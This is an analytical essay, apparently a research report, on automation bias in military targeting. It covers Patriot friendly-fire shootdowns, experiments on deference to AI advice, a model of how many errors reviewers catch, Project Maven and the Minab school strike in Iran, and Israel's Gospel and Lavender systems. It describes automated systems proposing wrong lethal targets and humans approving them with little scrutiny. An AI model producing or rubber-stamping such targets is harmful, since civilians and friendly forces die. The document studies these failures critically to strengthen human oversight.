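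The director's order was a positive act of the kind Article 36 requires, but the director did not mean to start an attack. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. An Army board of inquiry decided there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

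The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a somewhat different account of the official finding, in which operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. In Hawley's version, the original track did not correspond to any object. In both accounts, three groups of people accepted that a missile was coming, and their agreement did not prevent the shootdown of White's jet.

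### Software, training or bad odds?

The Patriots' main task was missile defence, and they engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable one. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, called this a substantial success but identified three weaknesses behind the friendly-fire incidents. The encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little data, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The Army also ran the Patriot largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks, but this war had about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

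Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two, or one per 20,500 sorties. But there were only nine real missiles, so two of the eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that rate unacceptable. Much of the danger comes from friendly aircraft outnumbering real threats so heavily that a system can endanger very few of them and still be wrong in a sizeable share of its engagements. An operator who knows only that the system is "very accurate" will trust its alarms too much.

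Hawley traces the problem to the design. The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use that mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for crews to engage them manually. The Army was pleased with how automatic mode performed, came to rely on it, and reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley had set out the risks in an unpublished paper in 1992. An Army briefing in July 2003 partly confirmed his diagnosis. Officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of their skills in tracking other aircraft had atrophied, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

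Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defence school, asked how to keep people alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried about a lack of vigilance and "unwarranted trust in automation".

*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on procurement. It argues that the Patriot's malfunction came from a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software, and that a better organizational culture in the Army could not have prevented it. This is plausible for the misclassification of the Tornado, since nobody at the battery had chosen the missile profile. It is less plausible for the launch, because if the board is right that a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft, a crew with different training could have avoided the accident with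 the same software.

### A smaller job for the operator

Bode and Watts argue that the Patriot is typical. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems and studied failures involving four: the Patriot, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the Buk missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and the Iranian battery that shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020.

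Bode and Watts found that each round of automation had moved operators further from controlling the system and closer to watching it. Operators have little to do for long periods, then get a few seconds to judge a process they no longer follow in detail. No government ever announced that this role was acceptable, but at least 89 militaries operate air-defence systems, and Bode and Watts think routine use has made the role seem normal. They call this an unspoken norm and fear it will undercut any treaty on human control.

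Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a ballistic missile defence system uses lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. In Hawley's experience, officials considered a similar requirement satisfied by little more than "a warm body" at the console. The Pentagon's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" could be interpreted just as loosely.

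Bode and Watts chose cases that had gone wrong, so the case studies are weaker evidence of how often operators lack control. The cases also do not all show excessive trust in machines. In 1988 the cruiser's crew disregarded correct instrument readings. Too little time and information can lead an operator to make a mistake in any mode. The Iranian crew in 2020 may have been operating manually, but they had about ten seconds to decide, could not reach their superiors, and had orders to expect cruise missiles.

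Defenders of automation reply that speed leaves no alternative. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) acknowledges that automation began because navies in the 1960s doubted that people could react quickly enough to low-flying anti-ship missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* also calls automation compelling for missile defence. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who insisted on approving each shot. The American response to the F/A-18 shootdown shows the danger of slowing down. The Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so this more or less took the Patriot out of the war, though luckily no more missiles came.

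The reply is convincing for ballistic missiles but much less so for the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down had a minute to decide and should have used more of it. The need for speed also doesn't explain why the missile profile was so broad or why a battery went to war without its communications equipment. It justifies automatic fire only against some targets, but Hawley describes the Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence it.

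Bode and Watts want international law to require operators to understand how the system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses, to understand the situation around them, and to be able to scrutinize the machine's choices. Understanding the system is a reasonable requirement for any weapon. But if operators had to be able to scrutinize every launch, that would probably rule out automatic defence against a salvo, and few governments would accept that.

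### Measuring deference

The shootdowns cannot show how much people defer to machines in general, because so many things went wrong at once. Experiments can isolate the effect, but they are less realistic. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is probably the largest with a military theme. It tested about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, the United States, Australia, China, Japan and South Korea.

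In a task similar to the Patriot crew's, participants had to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had either ten or seven seconds and the aeroplane's distinguishing features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training.

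Participants switched answers in 23% of the rounds with a suggestion, but this understates their deference because some suggestions matched their first answer. If suggestions were right half the time, about half of them contradicted the first answer, whatever the participant's skill. So participants gave way in nearly half of the disagreements, unless many abandoned answers that the adviser had just confirmed.

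The main finding was that how often people changed their answers on an AI's advice varied with their background in AI, an index of their knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answers about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people who knew a little, then fell to 16% for those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding. People changed their answers on AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, and 1.7 points more often when the AI was described as well tested. They followed a well-trained human slightly more than a well-tested AI, but preferred an unfinished AI to a human still in training.

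Switching is not necessarily an error, however. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5, so they had little accuracy to lose by taking advice, even bad advice. The low rate among AI experts is also based on few people, because only 25 of 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions entirely correctly.

Horowitz and Kahn defend testing the general public by arguing that the personnel who identify aircraft are fairly junior and have no special reason to do it differently. This seems wrong for Patriot crews, whom the Army had trained to trust the system. The experiment probably underestimates deference in real targeting for two other reasons. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, whereas the Patriot crew saw the missile symbol first. A real system that has been right for months also earns more trust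 than the experiment's, which was wrong half the time. On the other hand, participants might have been more careful if they had been about to kill someone.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) simulated the decision to kill more closely in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In two experiments, participants acting as drone operators briefly viewed a series of images, tried to tell enemies from civilians, and decided whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy dropped substantially. In the first experiment, it made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. The setting resembles a drone strike, but the participants were civilians and could check the advice only against their fading memory of the images. The result therefore applies most to reviewers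 who have no independent evidence, like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

### How many errors a reviewer catches

In a simple model of a review process, a reviewer checks a share *c* of a machine's recommendations and detects a share *d* of the errors in them. If errors are spread evenly across all recommendations, the reviewer catches *c* × *d* of the machine's errors. An officer who checks 80% of recommendations and spots half the errors in them catches 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, of all errors.

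The two terms are linked because both depend on time. For example, an officer might have a five-hour shift and software that is wrong 5% of the time. A ten-minute check might find 80% of errors, a three-minute check 50% and a thirty-second check 10%. These rates are invented, but any rates at which shorter checks find fewer errors would give a similar pattern.

| Recommendations per shift | How the officer spends the time | *c* | *d* | Share of errors caught | Errors missed |
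|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Ten minutes on each | 1 | 0.8 | 80% | 0.3 of 1.5 |
| 100 | Three minutes on each | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 2.5 of 5 |
| 100 | Ten minutes on 30, none on the rest | 0.3 | 0.8 | 24% | 3.8 of 5 |
| 600 | Thirty seconds on each | 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 27 of 30 |
| 600 | Ten minutes on 30, none on the rest | 0.05 | 0.8 | 4% | 28.8 of 30 |

With 600 recommendations, the officer can keep *c* high by looking at all of them briefly, or *d* high by looking at a few properly, but catches few errors either way. Fatigue can reduce both. If the officer starts approving every second recommendation unseen, the thirty-second routine catches only 5% of errors. Compared with the first row, the officer who spends thirty seconds on each recommendation has twenty times as many to review and misses ninety times as many errors, even though the software is just as accurate. The army could still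 truthfully announce that a person had reviewed every target, which is why the time Israeli officers spent on each target in Gaza matters so much.

In this model, the officer approves every unchecked recommendation. An army could instead drop those targets, and then no unchecked error would lead to a strike. The officer can also catch a larger share of the errors than *c* × *d* by choosing which recommendations to check. If 30 of the 100 recommendations contain 60% of the errors, because their targets are near homes or their confidence scores are low, spending ten minutes on each of those 30 catches 48% of all errors. But this works only when the machine's mistakes look doubtful, and the Tornado met every criterion for a missile.

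For that crew, *c* was 1, because they looked at the track and challenged it. But *d* was close to zero, because nothing they could see contradicted the machine. Extra reviewers don't help much in such cases. Two people who each find half the errors will together find 75% if they work from separate evidence, but may find no more than 50% if they look at the same screen.

The model also leaves out cases where a reviewer wrongly rejects a good recommendation. A reviewer who distrusted every recommendation would score well on *c* × *d* but would defend a base badly, because refusing to fire at a real missile can also kill people.

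### What helps

The most detailed current advice is *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a set of recommended practices from the University of Southern Denmark's AutoPractices Project, which Bode leads. The project drew on surveys, interviews and workshops with 49 people from technical, military, legal and political fields. Its recommendations are expert opinion about what should work, and the evidence for them varies.

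The Patriot cases most strongly support giving operators independent information. A working data link or a transponder reply could have given the crew that shot down the Tornado information that the missile symbol did not. After the accident, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and that cockpit warnings cover every kind of transponder failure. The AutoPractices Project similarly advises users to compare an AI system's output with other intelligence sources. It also recommends having several operators review targeting decisions, which will help only if the operators don't all depend on the same data.

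Some evidence supports delay. The toolkit recommends limiting the speed of decisions and using what it calls "tactical patience", and the Tornado inquiry suggests that even part of a minute can matter. But the standby rule before the F/A-18 shootdown also forced a delay, and it failed because it gave the director more time without making clear what the next order would do.

A better interface might have prevented that misunderstanding by warning that "ready" meant "fire" or by asking for a separate confirmation. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots, and recommends consistent design, especially for systems that engineers will keep upgrading. The AutoPractices Project recommends that screens show the data points that led to a target, offer several courses of action and avoid nudging users towards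 one. It also recommends that users help design and test the screens. More evidence takes longer to read, though, so an interface that raises *d* may lower *c* unless the army also reduces the number of recommendations.

Training is the most popular remedy, but its record is mixed. The survey results suggest that people who know AI well defer to it less, and Horowitz (2026) expects automation bias to decline as experience grows. But Horowitz and Kahn did not train anyone, so the experts may have differed from the other respondents in ways besides their knowledge of AI. The AutoPractices Project recommends continuous practice in questioning outputs, including rehearsals of unusual cases and outright failures. After 2003, the Army taught Patriot crews to question the system's classifications and added scenarios like the two shootdowns, but it did not substantially lengthen the training. Hawley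 reported that similar mistakes were still happening in tests by 2017, particularly when events did not follow the script.

Armies can also reduce the number of errors that reach the reviewer. The British board wanted a much tighter missile profile, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. That could have saved the Tornado without requiring more of the Patriot crew. But Bode and Watts point out that too narrow a profile could miss a real missile that flies a little more slowly or arrives from an unexpected angle.

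## Project Maven, from labelling drone video to the strikes on Iran

Project Maven began with an even narrower job than the Patriot's software, which only classified what its own radar picked up. In 2017 Maven's software drew boxes around objects in drone video. By 2026 its successor, the Maven Smart System, was combining scores of data sources and proposing targets. American forces reportedly relied on it in the war with Iran, where they struck more than 12,000 targets in under six weeks. Officials have said throughout that people make the decisions. That still appears to be true of the final order to strike, but computers have taken over much of the work that comes before it.

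Most of what outsiders know about the project comes from *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, notes that Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is secret. Manson interviewed hundreds of people, many of whom had reason to present the project well. But the book also contains plenty that embarrasses them, which makes the flattering parts easier to believe.

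### Boxes on drone video

By the mid-2010s, American drones were filming more video than people could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes five people who watched drone footage all day and still missed a lot. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, proposed that computer vision software, which finds and labels objects in images, scan the footage first. A colleague of Cukor's paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. In the demonstration, the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The demonstration persuaded Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, who approved Project Maven in April 2017.

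Work wanted AI in the field by the end of that year, and Cukor's team got it to a base in Somalia. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson said they chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset few people. The first version failed. The software assessed each frame of video separately, so it might recognise a truck in one frame and lose it in the next, which made the label flicker. It also labelled nearly everything in view. The special operators found the labels distracting and disconnected the software.

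The team then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work alongside the operators. Some of the problems were mundane. For example, marking a person with a solid blob could hide a weapon on their shoulder, while an outline left it visible. Opinions started to change during a live raid, when the software detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had seen.

Even so, more than half of Maven's detections in this early period were wrong, according to Kraus. This is compatible with the success in the bushes, because the figure measures how often the software's labels were false, not how many real people and vehicles it overlooked. Software that marks almost everything will catch some things that tired analysts miss. An analyst who is going to look again at every mark may accept that many errors in return for the extra finds, but they would be far too many for an officer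 about to order a strike.

By 2018, military users at more than 60 sites had Maven's software, including at least eight sites in Afghanistan. The team was also applying AI to text, photographs, and footage from security cameras and blimps. Maven mostly helped with finding targets, one of the six steps of dynamic targeting, and people still did most of the rest.

### Google's contract and its AI principles

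Cukor wanted to work with Google more than any other company. He first approached DeepMind, its AI laboratory, but got no response, and ended up with Google Cloud, which was looking for customers. He hoped it would supply the detection algorithms and a map on which an officer could click a dot to get its coordinates. Manson calls the map a kind of "Google Earth for war".

Many Google employees learned of the contract in 2018, and thousands signed a letter telling the company to stay out of the business of war. Google replied that its software flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only".

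This was a defensible description of what the code did in 2018. Labelling a truck in a video is a long way from attacking it, and the label might as easily protect a civilian as expose a fighter. But it was misleading about the project as a whole. People involved said publicly at the time that Maven had nothing to do with targeting, but Manson told Hendrix that her reporting shows targeting was the intention. An officer who wants coordinates from a map of enemy vehicles usually wants them for targeting. Lucy Suchman, who studies technology and war, and other researchers made a related objection in an open letter supporting the employees.

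Google decided not to renew the contract. It also published AI principles that promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would continue to work with armed forces in other areas. The promise did not clearly exclude Maven. If "weapon" means only the munition itself, software that labels drone video is not a weapon, and Google could have renewed the contract without breaking its principles.

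The protest ended Google's involvement, but the Maven team kept using the company's algorithms after the contract ran out in 2019. Until then, the algorithms had supported operations in Afghanistan. Another company maintained them until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work. Microsoft and Amazon were willing to take Google's place.

In February 2025, less than seven years after making it, Google dropped its promise about weapons and surveillance. Its revised principles commit it to "appropriate" human oversight, a vague term that the Pentagon's directive also uses. When Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude, resisted the Pentagon's contract terms in 2026, Google was among the companies more willing to accept them. Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon adviser, points out in his conversation with Manson how far the argument had moved. Google's staff had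 objected to any direct part in killing, while Anthropic accepted such a part and objected mainly to fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

### From a label to a proposed target

As Google was leaving, Cukor turned to Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had helped to introduce in Afghanistan in 2011. By combining scattered records, that software had once shown that American forces had raided the same location at least 20 times. This discovery required a usable record but no AI, and Cukor's complaint about the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan was largely that nobody kept such a record. From 2018, Palantir and a few other organisations developed competing prototypes of a Maven display, and Palantir's became the Maven Smart System.

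The system does several jobs that staff used to do with separate tools. A single digital map combines feeds of drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals, and some public sources such as social media posts. In March 2026, Manson cited 179 feeds as the latest public figure. Computer vision marks objects that may be targets. An operator can select a mark, compare what other sources show at the same place, and pass the coordinates on. The system can also pair a target with a weapon.

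For the truck that pulled out of the barn, one screen might show the drone's view of its long covered load, a satellite image of the barn from the previous week, and an intercepted radio call from the same field. An officer could learn in a minute what had once taken several phone calls, and the information would already be assembled into a case that the truck is a launcher.

Work had always wanted autonomy as well as a better map. He told Manson that AI was about pursuing autonomy, which he divided into "autonomy on the move", meaning robots and drones, and "autonomy at rest", meaning software that finds targets and matches them with weapons. The Maven Smart System is an example of autonomy at rest. It isn't fully automated, though Manson thinks it could become fully automated.

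The system's first large test came in Ukraine. After the Russian invasion in February 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps sent people to Europe to help run a targeting cell. At first the algorithms did badly because nobody had adapted them to snow or tanks. Staff collected more satellite images, called technology companies to demand better models, and had the algorithms retrained overnight on images of the long column of Russian vehicles heading for Kyiv.

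By May 2022 the corps was regularly sending the Ukrainians what it called "points of interest". These often included an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. The name, and perhaps the imprecision, helped the US government avoid saying that it was choosing targets in a war it had not joined. According to Kraus, the corps passed on 70 points on some days and 267 on its busiest. Sometimes the Ukrainians decided to send a weapon only seconds after the Americans discovered a point.

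This arrangement split verification between two armies. The Americans had the evidence, but the Ukrainians ordered the strike. Unless the Ukrainians sent their own drone to look, they had to trust an identification made by someone else or someone else's software.

Manson also studied how the system's developers saw the human role. They had identified six points in a decision cycle that involved a person. With the Maven Smart System, computers were replacing people at three of these points, and the person's role was becoming supervisory at another. A commander still made the final decision to strike. Her reporting dates from 2023 and 2024, so the division of labour may have changed since.

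One officer described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The officer seems to have been confirming what the software had identified, and other people may have reviewed the target before anyone fired. That makes the remark weaker evidence than critics often claim when they cite such remarks as proof that people approve killings without thinking. But any later reviewers would have received an identification that a human had already confirmed, and if that confirmation took two seconds, they may have trusted it too much.

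General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps during its early work for Ukraine, later agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system. "Ultimately all this stuff will become automated," he added. His view differs sharply from Google's claim about non-offensive uses and is hard to reconcile with Directive 3000.09, which largely does not cover headquarters software of this kind.

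Every American combatant command had the system by 2026, and NATO bought its own version in the spring of 2025.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reported striking 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Manson puts the total struck by American forces at about 6,000 after ten days, 7,800 by late March and more than 12,000 by early April. These figures do not show how many of the targets the software proposed, or how many of its proposals people turned down.

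Claims about AI in this campaign rest on quite different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| American forces used AI tools in the campaign | Official | Central Command's commander and a spokesperson both said so |
| The tools help to generate "points of interest" | Official | The spokesperson told Manson, as she recounts in Bateman and Manson |
| AI cuts some processes from days or hours to seconds | Official | The commander said so publicly |
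| The tools include the Maven Smart System and Claude | Reporting | Manson's own sources. Central Command had not named Maven when she spoke to Hendrix |
| Language models speed up the process but do not find targets through computer vision | Reporting | Manson, in Bateman and Manson |
| AI made the pace of the strikes possible | Inference | Manson says that the first day's total need not be due to AI |
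| Reviewers had too little time for each target | Inference | Critics reason from the pace and from earlier accounts of the software |

The spokesperson's phrase "points of interest" is the most informative official statement. The 18th Airborne Corps used the same phrase for the possible targets it sent to Ukraine. If Central Command means the same thing, it has acknowledged that AI helps to nominate targets, a larger role than tidying data. But the spokesperson may have used the phrase more loosely.

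Claude's role is less clear. Manson says that language models speed up the processes that allow a quick decision, but doesn't specify which processes. A model could, for example, summarise the reports on a site or check a target file for missing items. Even work like this can affect an approval, because an officer who reads a summary may not see what the model left out. If a file contains a note that the last good photograph is ten years old, the summary needs to include that note.

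Anthropic may not know what Claude did either. Manson told Hendrix that on classified networks no supplier can see everything its tools are used for. The limits Anthropic fought over with the Pentagon concerned fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, so they would not have ruled out Claude helping people choose targets abroad.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International USA identified the weapon as a precision-guided Tomahawk after examining video, photographs of fragments and satellite images. Iranian state media put the dead at 168, most of them children, and other counts are slightly lower. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guard compound.

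In September 2026, an expert mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council to investigate Iran reported that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission rejected the idea that a missile aimed at the compound had gone astray, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House and the State Department dismissed the report. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Central Command, had earlier testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

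The weapon probably hit the building someone had aimed it at, and the mistake was in choosing that building. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a September article relaying Bloomberg's reporting, says American military databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility although it was operating as a school. According to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, CNN had reported in July that senior commanders disregarded database notices warning that the intelligence on some targets in Iran was old.

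The software's part is less certain, and accounts of it have changed. In March, *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) reported that American investigators were considering human error, an AI-assisted targeting system, or both. Officials had called the involvement of AI unlikely. By October, however, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. This is probably right, but it does not come from a published inquiry.

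Pentagon officials say that Maven does not independently select or remove targets. Their statement is consistent with Bloomberg's report if "select" means making the final choice, because the software could have put the school on a list that a commander then approved.

Software that draws on a database will repeat the database's errors. If Maven recommended the school because the school's entry said "Revolutionary Guard", the old entry and the software both contributed, and so did whoever approved the recommendation without a recent photograph. Some analysts, however, see old intelligence and AI as competing explanations. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, thinks outdated intelligence, rather than AI itself, was likely responsible.

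The reported warnings make this case different from the Tornado shootdown, in which the crew had little time and no contrary information. The target at Minab was a building that could not move, and the database apparently contained a warning that some of its information was old. More time for each target would have helped only if someone had used it to act on the warning. The Iranian Red Crescent says that the school was hit twice, 40 minutes apart. If so, staff assessing the first strike might have noticed that it had hit a school before the second strike took place.

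It should not be hard for the Pentagon to find out what happened. Supporters of Maven told Manson that it could improve accountability because it tags every piece of data, so investigators can trace it through the system. If such a record exists for Minab, it would show whether the software proposed the school, which sources it used, and what the reviewers opened before they approved the strike. But three sources told CNN that the inquiry sat with a military command for months while leaders held off on ordering a standard review of the intelligence (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released any findings when EconoTimes reported Petraeus's remarks in late October.

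Officials have acknowledged one case in which AI helped with the targeting for a strike that killed an identified civilian. Marijan describes an investigation by *The Independent* and Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, into the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in an American strike in Iraq in 2024. The investigators call him the first publicly known victim of an AI-assisted strike. The acknowledgement does not establish that the AI made a mistake, or that a human team without it would have spared him.

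### Whether faster decisions are better ones

The military's case for Maven is strongest for targets that move. A rocket launcher may fire and drive off within minutes, so a staff that needs an hour to combine its sources will be too late to hit it. In Ukraine, the system helped a smaller army find the vehicles attacking it. Supporters expect it to matter even more in a war over Taiwan, where American forces might have to find Chinese ships quickly while China does the same to them. Donahue told Manson, "Your adversaries are going to choose for you that you have to do this."

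That argument supports acting quickly when the enemy forces the pace. Much of the first day's bombing in Iran was probably aimed at fixed sites that planners had studied in advance, and there is usually time to photograph a building again before striking it. The commander's claim that AI reduces days to seconds describes an advantage against a moving launcher, but taking days would have been better where a school stood next to a barracks.

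Supporters also say that better information saves civilians. In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten Afghan civilians. One member of the Maven team wrote that AI would have kept them alive, and blamed the Google protest for delaying it. The claim is possible but hard to test. Software could have stopped the strike by noticing a child near the car, but correctly labelling the car would have made no difference, because the question was who was in it and what they were doing. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained to Manson: "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how."

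Another team member had witnessed American forces firing on their own side in 2011. He argued that an algorithm would never have taken that shot and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The Tornado shootdown is a reason to doubt the second claim, though the first may still be right about the incident he saw. Computers are good at spotting patterns that frightened people overlook, and it makes sense to judge each system by both the mistakes it prevents and the ones it adds.

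Critics such as Marijan worry that as recommendations arrive faster than people can examine them, human judgment becomes "procedural rather than genuinely reflective", a concern close to automation bias. Kraus also raises the possibility that easier targeting leads commanders to order more strikes, including some in places where they would otherwise have held back. The total harm could then rise even if each strike were more accurate. For example, if 2% of 12,000 targets were wrong, there would be 240 mistakes. A slower process with a 4% error rate that struck only 3,000 targets would produce 120.

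The pace in Iran does not by itself show that approval was a formality. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but several officers can review targets at the same time. If each target needed ten minutes of one officer's attention, the total would be 167 hours of work, which fourteen officers could do in twelve-hour shifts. Central Command could surely find fourteen officers, and planners could have reviewed many of the targets before the war. To judge whether the review was more than a formality, we would need to know how long the officers spent on each target, how many independent sources they compared, and how often they rejected a target. Manson has asked for the first two. The rejection rate would be at least as useful, because a reviewer who approves every target isn't really reviewing them unless the software makes no mistakes.

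The changes Central Command made after Minab suggest that its earlier checks were too weak. It worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also use more open-source information about civilian activity and have stricter procedures for updating old targets before a strike. These changes are sensible, especially the use of open-source material, which can contradict a military database, but Maven still can't correct the database itself.

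The software has gained checks, but the military has lost people whose job was to make them. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025 and lowered the level of authorization needed for lethal force. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one and was using AI instead. Software may be able to flag more suspicious entries than ten people could find, but somebody has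 to investigate each one and have the authority to delay a strike while they do.

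## Lavender and the Gospel: target lists in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers have told reporters how long they spent on each target in the Gaza war, but the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes most of their figures. American officials have not given such figures for Iran. The Israeli figures concern two systems: the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which nominates buildings and other structures, and Lavender, which rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Human Rights Watch (2024) classes neither as an autonomous weapon, because a person decides separately whether to attack what the software recommends.

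The war began after Hamas-led gunmen killed up to 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023 and took about 250 hostages. More than 15,000 Palestinians died in the first two months of the Israeli air campaign, according to Gaza's health ministry, which doesn't separate civilians from fighters. These figures appear in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials.

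### The Gospel

In a statement quoted by the Northeast Herald, the IDF said the Gospel extracts up-to-date intelligence and produces a recommendation for an analyst, with the goal of "a complete match" between that recommendation and the analyst's own identification. This is an odd goal for a safeguard, because the two would match whether the software had learned to work as well as a careful analyst or the analysts had stopped disagreeing with it.

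Less is public about how the Gospel works. The Washington Post's account, carried by the NZ Herald, describes machine-learning software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms. Kingsley describes a system that cross-references phone conversations, satellite images and mobile signals, and says intelligence units used such systems to locate militants. The distinction between a system for buildings and a system for people is therefore not clear-cut, since the army may target a house because of who lives there.

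The Gospel's main effect was to increase the supply of targets. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, saying that the army used to produce perhaps 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its AI-based system produced 100 a day in 2021. In the wars of 2014 and 2021, the air force struck between 100 and 200 targets a day and, according to intelligence sources, ran out of targets with any military value. In the first 35 days of the 2023 war, it struck 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day, without running out. Nobody outside the IDF knows how many of these came from the Gospel, though the military said it was using AI to select many of its targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). A former intelligence officer told +972 that a person would look at each target before the attack but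 "need not spend a lot of time" on it.

The army chose some of the most criticized targets as a matter of policy. In the first five days, 1,329 of 2,687 targets were what the army calls "power targets", such as residential towers, banks and government offices. Sources who had worked on such strikes in earlier wars said the purpose was to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. The air force's chief of staff said every attack had a legitimate military target. IHL has no category of power targets, so each tower has to qualify as a military objective like any other building.

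David Omand, a former head of the British surveillance agency GCHQ, warned against blaming the software for what happens in Gaza. He told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because "human beings have the wrong rules". That fairly describes the power targets, but it is less convincing for Lavender, where the dispute is also about whether the software identified the right people.

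### How Lavender scores people

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. They said Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone above it became a potential target.

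In a lecture in February 2023, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool for "finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which engineers give the software a set of people whom the army already regards as militants and a much larger set of unlabelled people. The software looks for characteristics that distinguish the first group, then searches for them in the second.

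A book by Unit 8200's commander lists characteristics that this kind of system might use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. In peacetime, someone who had done all three might merit a closer look. By November 2023 the same behaviour was much weaker evidence, because the war had displaced about 1.7 million people and residents were losing phones, lending them and giving them away.

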